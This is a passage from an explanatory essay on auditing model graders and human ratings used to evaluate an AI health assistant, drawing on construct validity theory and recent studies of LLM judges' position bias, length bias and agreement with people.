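If specialists gave the richer labels and general practitioners the ordinary ones, the gap would reflect both the extra time and the difference between the two professions. Drawing both groups at random from the same pool prevents this. The company should also get a second ordinary label on some answers. The average gap between the first and second ordinary labels should be close to zero, and if it isn't, something is wrong with the procedure.

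Parts of this design are published practice in other settings. The rest is inference from the theory of surrogates:

| Part of the design | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Comparing randomly assigned conditions | Published practice in medical trials such as CAST |
| Comparing effects across many interventions | Published practice in medicine, as in Buyse and colleagues; Schultzberg extends it to AI products |
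| Testing the average error in each group | Published method for model outputs and human responses, in Persson and colleagues |
| Using a richer label in place of the final outcome | Inference |
| Explaining the gap by features of the answers | Inference, from the causes of the surrogate paradox |
| Repeating the test after training | Inference, from Prentice's point that validity depends on the treatment |

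### Which results would count against the assumption

Suppose three clinicians spend half an hour each on a richer label, with the patient's record in front of them. At $100 an hour, that costs $150 per answer, or $60,000 for 100 answers from each of four policies. These are invented results, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for the gap on single answers:

| Policy | Ordinary label, Y | Richer label, R | Gap, R − Y | 95% interval for the gap |
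| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old version | 0.74 | 0.70 | −0.04 | −0.09 to 0.01 |
| New version | 0.78 | 0.66 | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.07 |
| Reassuring version | 0.80 | 0.58 | −0.22 | −0.27 to −0.17 |
| Blunt version | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.07 |

If the richer labels are close to the ideal, these results contradict every version of the bridge assumption in the earlier table. The gaps for the new and reassuring versions are clearly below zero, so ordinary ratings give the wrong levels for them. The gaps also differ between policies by far more than chance would explain, so ordinary ratings are also unreliable for comparing policies. If all four gaps had been −0.12, the levels would be wrong but the comparisons between policies would still be right.

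Ordinary ratings put the new version 0.04 ahead of the old one, while richer labels put it 0.04 behind. The experiment shows that the ordinary comparison is unreliable, but it doesn't show which version is better. If richer labels have a standard deviation of 0.3 and we treat the answers as independent, the 95% interval for the new version's score minus the old version's runs from −0.12 to 0.04, which includes zero.

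Small differences in the gap matter when the versions are close. In an example from Schultzberg, a grader approves 90% of good answers and rejects 95% of bad ones, and a change raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. If the grader approves only 87% of the new version's good answers, this improvement of 2 percentage points looks like a decline of 0.25 points. The same arithmetic applies to clinicians who judge one style slightly more harshly. But with 100 answers per policy, the company can reliably detect only differences in gaps of about 0.10 or more. To detect a difference of 0.05, it would need about 390 answers from each of two policies, and the richer labels would cost roughly $118,000.

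The company could reduce this cost by collecting ordinary labels for a large sample and richer labels for a smaller one, using the richer labels only to estimate the gap. Four policies would still be too few to estimate a trial-level R². Even the 22 colorectal trials left a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.68. If the company has kept answers from dozens of past versions, it could collect richer labels for a sample of each version's answers and check whether changes in Y predicted changes in R.

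### Finding out why, and testing again after training

Relating the gap to features of existing answers is a good start, but features tend to occur together. If reassuring answers are also longer, a regression may attribute to length an error that reassurance causes. Editing the answers gives more convincing evidence. The company could add a sentence of unearned reassurance to a random half of 200 answers, then collect both kinds of label for all 200. If the sentence raises ordinary ratings by 0.06 and richer ones by 0.01, it accounts for a gap of −0.05.

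The company can then try to predict the gap for a policy it hasn't tested. Suppose overconfident answers have an average gap of −0.30 and other answers have none. A policy that is overconfident 40% of the time should have a gap of −0.12. If the measured gap is −0.20, either overconfident answers have a larger gap in this policy or raters are missing something else. This tests comparability for the gap, and a correct prediction would give the company some reason to use its estimate on similar policies.

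Training needs a separate test because it can change the answers in ways that none of the original policies did. The company could save the assistant at several points during training and collect both labels for each saved version. If Y keeps rising while R levels off or falls, the ordinary ratings are no longer a good guide to the changes training makes. The company must not use the richer labels to train the assistant or to choose which saved version to release, or the assistant may learn to exploit errors in those labels too.

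The company should keep collecting some richer labels after release. Schultzberg points out that once a company acts on scores alone, it no longer sees the outcomes that would reveal a change in what the scores mean. The proposed remedy is to run a full test on a random fraction of the changes that look safe. For the health assistant, this would mean collecting richer labels even for some new versions with excellent ordinary ratings.

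### The richer label is still a proxy

If R and Y have different averages, they can't both be right on average. The difference is evidence against Y only if there is reason to trust R more. Extra time usually helps clinicians notice a buried warning, but it can also lead them to overthink a simple answer.

The company can estimate the range of possible bridge errors by assuming a limit on how far R might be from Y\*. Suppose it believes that a policy's average richer label is within 0.10 of the ideal. Leaving sampling error aside, the reassuring version's bridge error is then between −0.32 and −0.12, so the assumption fails for that version. The old version's error is between −0.14 and 0.06, so it could be zero. Even if the gap were exactly zero, the error could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.10. So if the company has some trust in the richer labels, the experiment can refute the assumption,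 but it can't prove it.

One response is to use several kinds of richer label with different weaknesses, such as ratings from specialists who have more time and from patients who rate the advice a month later. The company could also use medical records, which don't depend on anyone's opinion of the writing, but serious harm is rare and often has causes other than the advice.

Agreement between different kinds of richer label is weaker evidence if they tend to miss the same biases. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that ordinary ratings are biased. Each kind of richer label would fail to show a real bias 30% of the time, and would correctly show no bias 90% of the time when there is none. If three kinds all show no bias and their errors are independent, the chance of a bias falls to 0.3³ / (0.3³ + 0.9³), or about 4%. If they always make the same errors, the second and third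 add no information, and the chance is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%. In CAST, several kinds of non-fatal event showed no difference between the groups, so none of them revealed the danger.

The company can also vary the amount of enrichment, for instance by giving judges two minutes, ten minutes or an hour. If the average rating falls from 0.78 to 0.68 and then to 0.67, more time probably won't change it much. But the rating may have levelled off only because the judges lack something they can't get from more time, such as the patient's record.

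The company can end the regress if it has defined Y\* by a stated procedure, such as having the five specialists spend two hours each on every answer. It can then run that procedure on a random sample of answers. Those labels measure Y\* directly, so the experiment tests the bridge assumption itself, with only sampling error left. At $100 an hour, labelling 100 answers would cost $100,000, and the result still wouldn't show that the specialists' verdict should be the target.

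## What does a construct validity audit examine?

Ratings can be checked against richer labels, and those against still richer ones, but even the richest labels can be questioned. Psychologists had the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence, because they couldn't observe either quality directly to compare it with the scores. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a quality a construct and suggested a different way to check the scores. The helpfulness of an answer is also a construct, so a company can use their method to audit a model grader, or the clinicians it is meant to imitate.

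### What psychologists mean by validity

Cronbach and Meehl work out what else should be true if a test measures the construct, then check whether it is. In their example, students with high scores on a test sweat more when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, the scores should correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a student is and with how badly electric shocks disrupt the student's thinking. If it measures ambition, they should correlate with career aims. In the example, the scores correlate at 0.45 and 0.55 with the two signs of anxiety and hardly at all with career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation.

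Cronbach and Meehl called the web of predictions around a construct its nomological network. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been flawed. If the company finds that people don't follow the advice in high-scoring answers, the grader may be unable to recognise helpful advice, or people may often ignore it.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a standard check. Different ways of measuring one quality should agree (convergent evidence), and measures of different qualities shouldn't agree too closely (discriminant evidence). Two scores may also agree only because they come from the same method, so researchers measure at least two qualities in at least two ways. Here are some invented correlations for a grader and a group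 of clinicians:

| | Grader, helpfulness | Grader, politeness | Clinicians, helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader, politeness | 0.80 | | |
| Clinicians, helpfulness | 0.45 | 0.40 | |
| Clinicians, politeness | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The grader's helpfulness scores correlate more strongly with its own politeness scores (0.80) than with the clinicians' helpfulness scores (0.45, which would look respectable on its own). The clinicians' scores for helpfulness and politeness correlate at only 0.30, so the grader is probably scoring a general impression under both headings.

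Messick later argued that all evidence about what a score means is evidence of construct validity. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists five kinds of evidence in this tradition: the content of the test, how people arrive at their answers, how the parts of the test relate to each other, how the scores relate to other measures, and what happens when people use the scores. Messick also distinguished two ways a measure can go wrong, by leaving out part of the construct or by picking up something outside it.

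Kane (1992) treated validation as an argument whose steps people should write down and test. For the health assistant, the argument might be that the grader's scores predict clinicians' ratings, that the test prompts resemble what users ask, that clinicians' ratings match the idealised judgement on average (the bridge assumption), and that the company should therefore release the higher-scoring version.

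*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) rejected much of this tradition. It holds that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations with other measures are not enough to show this. The most direct way to test the causal condition is to change the quality of an answer and see whether the score changes. The condition that the attribute exists is harder to meet for something like tone, which may have no right rating.

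### Reliable scores can still be wrong

A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), a language model scored consultation documents five times each for qualities such as concern about safety. The runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations of 0.994 to 0.996, where 1 is the maximum. They would have agreed just as well if the model had misread the documents in the same way every time.

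Agreement between a model and people is also a form of reliability. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters judged from transcripts of speed dates how attracted the daters were. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters exchanged contact details. Both the model and the people took negation as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts it weakly predicted attraction. Calibrating the model against the human ratings would have preserved this mistake.

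### An audit in eight steps

The table adapts these ideas to a grader that scores the health assistant's answers for helpfulness. The thresholds are invented, and the company should set its own before seeing any results.

| Step | Data needed | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Define helpfulness | A written definition, and borderline answers that several people classify independently | People who have read the definition still disagree about a third of the answers |
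| 2. Check that the rubric covers it | The rubric, real user questions, and lists by doctors and patients of what makes an answer helpful | Most lists include "urgent advice comes first", but the rubric doesn't |
| 3. Check that sub-scores measure separate qualities | The grader's sub-scores and overall scores, and experts' sub-scores for the same answers | Accuracy and clarity correlate at 0.95 for the grader but 0.40 for the experts |
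| 4. Compare with other measures | Helpfulness and another quality, each measured by at least two methods | Helpfulness scores follow the grader's politeness scores more closely than clinicians' ratings of helpfulness |
| 5. Change irrelevant features | Pairs of answers that people consider equally helpful, such as one with headings and one without | Headings raise the average score by more than 0.02 |
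| 6. Change relevant features | Pairs in which people agree that one answer is worse, for instance because it lacks a warning | The worse answer gets a lower score in fewer than 80% of pairs |
| 7. Check later outcomes | A follow-up survey of users who received high- or low-scoring answers at random | Users with high-scoring answers are no more likely to know when to see a doctor |
| 8. Examine the consequences of use | Scores and outcomes before and after the company starts relying on the grader, for each group of users | Scores rise, but users with limited English understand less |

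### Defining the quality and covering it

Many benchmarks would have trouble with the first two steps. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. The benchmarks' creators defined what they wanted to measure in 78.2% of cases, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended quality, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% drew all their questions from easily available datasets.

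These percentages are approximate because the reviewers often disagreed. On 46 articles that two people reviewed, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.52. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used model graders, so the review mostly concerns the choice of questions and scoring rules.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- define the quality being measured;
- measure only that quality;
- choose questions that represent the task;
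- acknowledge the limits of reused data;
- check whether models saw the questions during training;
- compare models statistically;
- analyse the errors;
- justify the claim to validity.

They apply this list to GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, although models have probably seen some of the questions in training. Because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, interpreting the scores as a measure of logical reasoning requires a further argument. Cronbach and Meehl likewise wrote that researchers validate an inference from a test, not the test itself.

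Poor coverage can lead a whole field to the wrong conclusion. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the early years of a public competition for web search systems. Links between pages are extremely useful for web search, but several teams that tried using them concluded that links didn't help and probably did harm. They reached this conclusion because the competition's tasks and relevance criteria didn't represent how people use the web. Landesberg and Narayan's grading instructions have a similar gap, because they left out accuracy.

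The wording of a rubric may also influence the scores. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a simple model predicted graders' verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone. This could mean that the wording influenced the graders, but a perfect grader's verdicts would also be predictable if some criteria were harder to meet than others. For example, more answers will satisfy "mentions seeing a doctor" than "gives the correct dose for a child". Running the same model on experts' verdicts would show how much of this predictability comes from difficulty.

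### Do the sub-scores mean anything?

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, audited Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. A grader compares each system's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gives an overall verdict. If the verdict follows from the five sub-scores, a formula should be able to predict it from them. Feuer and colleagues tried a weighted sum and a more flexible formula with squares and products of the sub-scores. They called the share of variation that the better formula explained "schematic adherence". This is the share that neither formula explained:

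| Grader | Unexplained variation in the verdict |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

A grader can follow its rubric and still leave a large share of the variation in its verdicts unexplained. Graders were instructed to consider how much each criterion mattered for the type of question, but the formula used the same weights for every question. Suppose two unrelated criteria vary equally, and the first decides the verdict on half the questions while the second decides it on the other half. The best weighted sum then explains only 50% of the variation, even though the grader followed its instructions. Some unexplained variation may also come from verdicts that Feuer and colleagues couldn't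 extract from the grader's output and counted as ties. Still, different weights for different questions are unlikely to explain why one grader left 26% unexplained and another 90% under the same rubric.

They also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, and concluded that the graders couldn't tell the criteria apart. The correlations could also arise because systems that give more correct answers often give more complete ones too. To separate the two explanations, one would need experts' sub-scores for the same answers, or answers that are complete but wrong. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high correlations within a test support its validity only if the theory of the construct predicts them.

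When Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which place all the systems on a single scale, the sub-scores explained 99.8% of the variation. They argue this conversion hides how uncertain the judgements are. Some of the increase is probably harmless, because combining verdicts on hundreds of questions also averages out noise.

### A statistic that measures the wrong thing

Part of Feuer and colleagues' analysis uses Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, or how closely the items in a test agree with each other. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows why internal consistency can be a poor measure of a grader's quality. If all the answers in a test are about equally good, there are no real differences for the items to agree on, and internal consistency is low even for a perfect grader.

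Zhu constructed short answers to science questions so that the correct verdict on every checklist item was known in advance. On 180 of these answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. The internal consistency of its verdicts was 0.522, compared with 0.523 for the correct verdicts, so a team that required at least 0.7 would have rejected even a grader that made no errors. In simulations with the same error rate, internal consistency ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

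Zhu accepts that Feuer and colleagues' comparison between graders avoids this problem, because the graders all judged the same benchmark. But a grader that repeats its mistakes can get a higher alpha than one that makes scattered mistakes, so the most consistent grader may not be the most accurate. Error rates measured against known answers are more useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the points missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the model's 85 errors, so a team would know which items to rewrite.

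### Comparing the grader with other measures

Convergent evidence is stronger when the methods are more independent. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), four language models rated 50 conversations for empathy without seeing the grader's rubric. Their average rating correlated at 0.748 with the grader's scores. The scores therefore didn't depend entirely on one rubric or one model, but all the raters were language models and may share a bias toward the same kind of sympathy. Ratings from people who had been looking for support would be stronger evidence.

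A grader can also agree with people by relying on surface features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built predictors that used only features such as length and punctuation. These predictors picked the winner 67.4% of the time in MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human votes. A grader that agrees with 70% of the votes may therefore be relying on little more than length and formatting. The votes may themselves reflect a preference for certain surface features, which would be a problem with Y.

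When the grader and the clinicians disagree, Thomas and colleagues would want to check the validity of both before blaming either. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, people first accepted the thermometer because it roughly matched their sense of hot and cold, but later trusted it more than their senses because it gave more regular results and fitted a theory of heat. A grader could likewise prove more accurate than the clinicians, but the company would need evidence other than the clinicians' ratings to find out.

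### Editing the answers

Steps 5 and 6 belong together because a grader that gives every answer the same score passes all of step 5, and one that changes its score after any edit passes much of step 6.

Chen and colleagues tested seven graders on relevant and irrelevant edits to sentences about scientific results. The relevant edits made a claim go beyond its evidence, for instance by changing "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins". The irrelevant edits changed only things like formatting or word order. Three people labelled each pair of original and edited sentences without knowing which had been edited, and the researchers kept the 246 relevant and 96 irrelevant edits for which a majority agreed with the intended label.

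The researchers turned each grader's scores into verdicts, using a cut-off at which at least 90% of irrelevant edits did not change the verdict. On average, the verdict stayed the same for 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed for only 31.9% of relevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on relevant edits, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, at 9.3%. Verdicts changed for 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as "some" to "all", but for only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may".

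A less strict cut-off would have picked up more of the relevant edits but also more of the irrelevant ones. Most of the graders were small, cheap models, and overclaiming isn't the same as unhelpfulness. The experiment is still a good template because people decided which edits should matter.

That decision was sometimes difficult. The researchers dropped two kinds of supposedly irrelevant edit, both of which lengthened sentences, because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the meaning had changed. Some early padding phrases, such as "as is well known", did add a claim. In the health example, people might also disagree about whether headings only decorate an answer or help a worried reader find the warning.

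### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A grader can pass many comparisons and still rely on a feature that only tends to accompany the quality. Pita gives an example from Ashwin and colleagues, who had four language models classify 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the 19 categories, the models' errors depended on who was speaking. Some errors were large enough to reverse the sign of a relationship, such as the one between being a refugee and having low ambitions for a child's education. A model the researchers trained on human classifications had this problem in only one category.

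Pita proposes a method called grain calibration. Researchers split a construct into yes-or-no questions that a language model can answer from the text, and require it to quote a passage in support of each answer. An explicit rule, fitted to human verdicts, then combines the answers. For the calf reply, the questions might be:

1. Does the reply mention a blood clot?
2. Does it tell the woman to see a doctor today?
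3. Does this advice come before the stretching exercises?

If the fitted rule puts all its weight on the first question, it rewards any mention of a clot, even one the woman may never read. The researchers would notice this by comparing the weights with their theory of helpfulness, and could then revise the questions.

The method makes a grader easier to inspect, but a quoted passage shows that the text contains some evidence, not that the model relied on it. The rule learns its weights from human verdicts, so it can also learn a bias that the raters share, unless the researchers recognise the bias in the weights. Pita leaves the full demonstration to a later paper. *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026), which applies the method in Portuguese, adds that this kind of evidence doesn't establish that the scores predict anything.

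### Outcomes and consequences

Reliable test scores may not predict behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 language models tests of sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had designed for people. The scores were moderately reliable, but they didn't match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and some correlated negatively with it.

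For the health assistant, the company could randomly give users a high-scoring or low-scoring answer, excluding any that doctors consider unsafe, and ask them a week later whether they knew when to seek care. Without random assignment, easy questions could produce both high scores and good outcomes, making the grader look better than it is.

The last step is to check what happens once people act on the scores. Cronbach and Meehl noted that if coaching improves pupils' test scores but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of ability. Training an assistant against a grader is a form of coaching, so a grader that passed the first seven steps may still fail this one. Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity doesn't include consequences, but a company has to consider them whether or not they count as part of validity.

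### Do tests for people work on machines?

Some critics doubt that researchers should borrow psychologists' instruments at all. *Position* (2025) argues for new tests designed for AI, because comparing groups requires measurement invariance, which means that people or systems with the same level of a quality have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Language models often fail a basic version of this requirement. According to *GYROval* (2026), Meyer and colleagues found that a general tendency to answer in a certain way accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in models' questionnaire answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

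These objections mainly concern tests in which a model answers questions about itself. In a grader audit, the company measures answers, and the groups it compares are the versions of the assistant that wrote them. Measurement invariance then means that equally helpful answers get the same scores whichever version wrote them. A rubric that works for clinicians also needs to be checked again when a language model applies it, because the model may interpret the words differently.

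Psychologists developed these methods but don't always follow them. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test their measures as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

### From an audit to the bridge assumption

An audit of the grader reveals problems with S. To learn about the bridge assumption, the company has to run the same checks on its clinicians' ratings.

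Suppose the company adds headings to 200 answers, and clinicians rate the versions with headings 0.05 higher on average. If headings make no difference to Y\* by definition, the average bridge error must be 0.05 lower with headings than without. The bridge assumption therefore fails for at least some of these answers. But the company can't tell whether the average error went from 0 to −0.05, from 0.05 to 0, or from −0.20 to −0.25.

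Relevant edits are even less informative about the size of the error. If moving the clot warning to the top raises the clinicians' ratings by only 0.02, the clinicians probably give its position too little weight. But the panel's rating might have risen by 0.05 or by 0.60, and the audit can't show which.

Cronbach and Meehl thought researchers could put limits on how valid a test is. If a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which they suppose has nothing to do with creativity, at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores is irrelevant to creativity. If it correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36%. The relevant share would then lie between 36% and 84%. But these are shares of variation, and bridge error is a difference between averages. If clinicians overrated every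 answer by the same amount, the shares would stay the same.

The audit can still help the company decide where to collect richer labels, which do give an estimate of an error's size. If clinicians react to headings and overlook late warnings, the company should collect these labels for plenty of answers with headings and plenty with late warnings. It can also use the direction of an error to narrow the range in a sensitivity analysis. An audit that finds no errors is less informative, because it covers only the features that somebody thought to change. If nobody tries adding unearned reassurance, the company won't find out that its clinicians reward it.

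## Where do model graders disagree with the people they replace?

An audit is easier to plan if the company knows which mistakes graders usually make. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgements, mostly on which of two answers is better. The pairs came from three benchmarks, MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons by human experts), JudgeBench (350 pairs labelled for objective correctness) and RewardBench (2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer).

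### How much of the agreement is luck?

Two raters who answered at random would still agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each gave out the same number of each verdict, but to randomly chosen answers. In this invented example, a clinician and a grader each classify 100 everyday replies and 100 replies about emergencies as safe or unsafe:

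| | Both "safe" | Both "unsafe" | Only clinician "safe" | Only grader "safe" | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday | 82 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |
| Emergencies | 42 | 42 | 8 | 8 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |

The clinician and the grader each label 90 of the 100 everyday replies safe, so they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). They actually agree on 84%, and the grader labels only two of the clinician's ten unsafe replies as unsafe.

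Kappa also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe answers. If the grader matched the clinician on 84% of the safe everyday replies and 84% of the unsafe ones, as it does for emergencies, its kappa on everyday replies would still be only 0.43. So it's risky to compare kappas from different sets of answers.

On MT-Bench, the graders that Norman and colleagues tested agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each grader's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its percentage agreement. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason, can't explain the whole gap. MT-Bench has three possible verdicts (either answer wins, or they tie), and if these are about equally common, chance agreement is one third. An agreement rate of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.78, but the reported kappa is 0.48.

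Most of the remaining drop probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. If so, the graders' main difficulty on MT-Bench is recognising when people see no difference between two answers. The average drops on JudgeBench and RewardBench were 24 and 10 points, of which about 21 and 9 are explained by a chance agreement of 50%.

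The best grader also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where it picked the correct answer 66% of the time and chance would give 50%. (The paper's abstract gives the largest change as 14 places, but the kappas it reports put this one at 15.) The exact places on MT-Bench mean little, because the kappas of neighbouring graders differ by less than 0.01 on average and each is uncertain by roughly 0.03. On JudgeBench, though, Llama's kappa was 0.28, compared with 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. A grader can predict fairly well which answer people like and still be bad at finding the correct one. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' reasoning, so some graders might do better in normal use.

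### Consistent, but biased by order

Norman and colleagues also repeated the same comparisons several times and showed each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable grader, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but it chose the item in one position 69% of the time. An unbiased grader would have chosen each position 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and chose its favoured position about 62% of the time. The high repeatability isn't surprising, because the researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely output.

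The bias varied widely, even among one company's models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. Across 17 graders, swapping the order of the two answers changed an average of 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

Showing the answers in random order stops position bias from favouring either version, but the bias still makes the preferred version's lead look smaller than it is. Suppose a grader picks whichever answer comes first in 20% of comparisons and prefers the new version in 70% of the others. The new version then wins 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% of all comparisons, instead of 70%.

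### Do graders prefer long answers?

Earlier studies reported that graders strongly favour long answers. According to Norman and colleagues, research from 2023 attributed 20% to 40% of the variance to such effects. When they correlated the difference in length between two answers with the grader's verdict, no grader's correlation exceeded 0.011. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02.

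They conclude that length bias is now a much smaller practical problem, at least with the one set of instructions they used. But their test has no human baseline. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, surface features such as length predicted the human votes on MT-Bench fairly well. Graders that agree with those same votes about 80% of the time would presumably favour longer answers at least a little, so the near-zero correlations are odd.

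*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* does compare graders with people. Its model gives every answer a hidden score for how much people like it, and assumes that the grader's hidden score is a multiple of this plus contributions from measurable features:

grader's score = β × people's score + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × bold text + …

If every γ is zero, the grader may use the scale differently from people but has no systematic preference of its own. The researchers estimated these numbers for six graders, using 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena and about 2,800 rated answers from BigGen Bench. They started with 47 features and combined those that tended to occur together.

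The length coefficient was negative for all six graders on both datasets, so the graders gave less credit for length than people did. On Chatbot Arena, it was −0.54 for GPT-4.1 and −2.05 for the smaller GPT-4.1-nano. Suppose people like two answers equally, and a grader would be equally likely to prefer either if they were the same length. If one answer is longer by one standard deviation, the chance that the grader prefers it falls to about 37% for GPT-4.1 and about 11% for GPT-4.1-nano, ignoring ties.

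The graders also gave less credit than people did for creative and engaging answers on Chatbot Arena, and more credit for bold text. The six graders had similar biases, which the researchers think come from similar training. They found no statistically significant differences on technical questions, but that sample was smaller. Because they used existing answers without editing them, the coefficients may partly reflect other things that go with length.

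Padding an answer with empty text tests for verbosity bias more directly. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, did this with LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead graders. Their measure of the bias was 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the larger MiniMax models.

These results don't necessarily conflict. People may like long answers because they tend to contain more useful information, and a grader can give too little credit for that information while also giving credit for padding. The health company needs to know whether length raises its grader's scores by more or less than it raises the clinicians' ratings. If it raises the grader's scores by less, a penalty for long answers would make the grader and the clinicians disagree more.

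### Replacing the grader, or adding more

Switching to a newer or larger grader may not solve such problems. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets. Only two of the 18 comparisons between neighbouring models showed an improvement that remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46% to 62% between these two models. But on PandaLM, a broader dataset, the largest Qwen3 model scored 77% and the smallest 78%.

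No grader was best on every dataset. Graders that were more accurate on LLMBar tended to be less sensitive to answer order, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed its verdict on 14.7% of pairs when the two answers were swapped. A company that replaces its grader therefore has to check the new one on the kind of answers the company needs graded. It should also have both graders score the same old answers, because otherwise it can't tell whether scores rose because the assistant improved or because the new grader gives higher scores.

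Another idea is to take a majority vote of several graders. If five graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But graders often make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues measure this with an error correlation, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the graders are always right or wrong together. With a correlation of 0.7, their formula gives the majority vote an accuracy of only 81%.

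When a panel consisted of one model asked repeatedly, the correlations on LLMBar were 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. The paper's formula predicted the accuracy of these panels to within 0.02, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 0.08 on LLMBar and 0.09 on PandaLM. Panels of different models also did worse than independence would predict.

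*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much the same with stronger graders. It combined graders by median score in three ways, and none was clearly better than the best single member on any dataset. In 83 cases where a specialised grading model was confident but disagreed with the reference label, the median of three language models gave the same answer as the specialised model 82 times. The models may be making the same mistakes, but some of the labels could also be wrong, as with the votes in Han and Kim's data.

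Debate between graders is harder to assess. When Yang and colleagues let Qwen3-1.7B debate a much stronger model, the accuracy of the final verdicts rose by about 30 percentage points. That might only mean that the weaker model adopted the stronger model's verdicts. The researchers also didn't record how often their software failed to read a verdict and substituted a default, so they don't treat the result as evidence that debate works.

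### Graders that judge their own kind

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour answers from its own model or model family. In the code experiment described earlier, it was hard to distinguish from a general lack of skill. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) offers a better comparison because it also measured how often human experts agreed with each other. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal document or preparing a spreadsheet. Experts in each occupation compared work by AI systems with work by other professionals, without labels showing which was which, and took over an hour per comparison on average.

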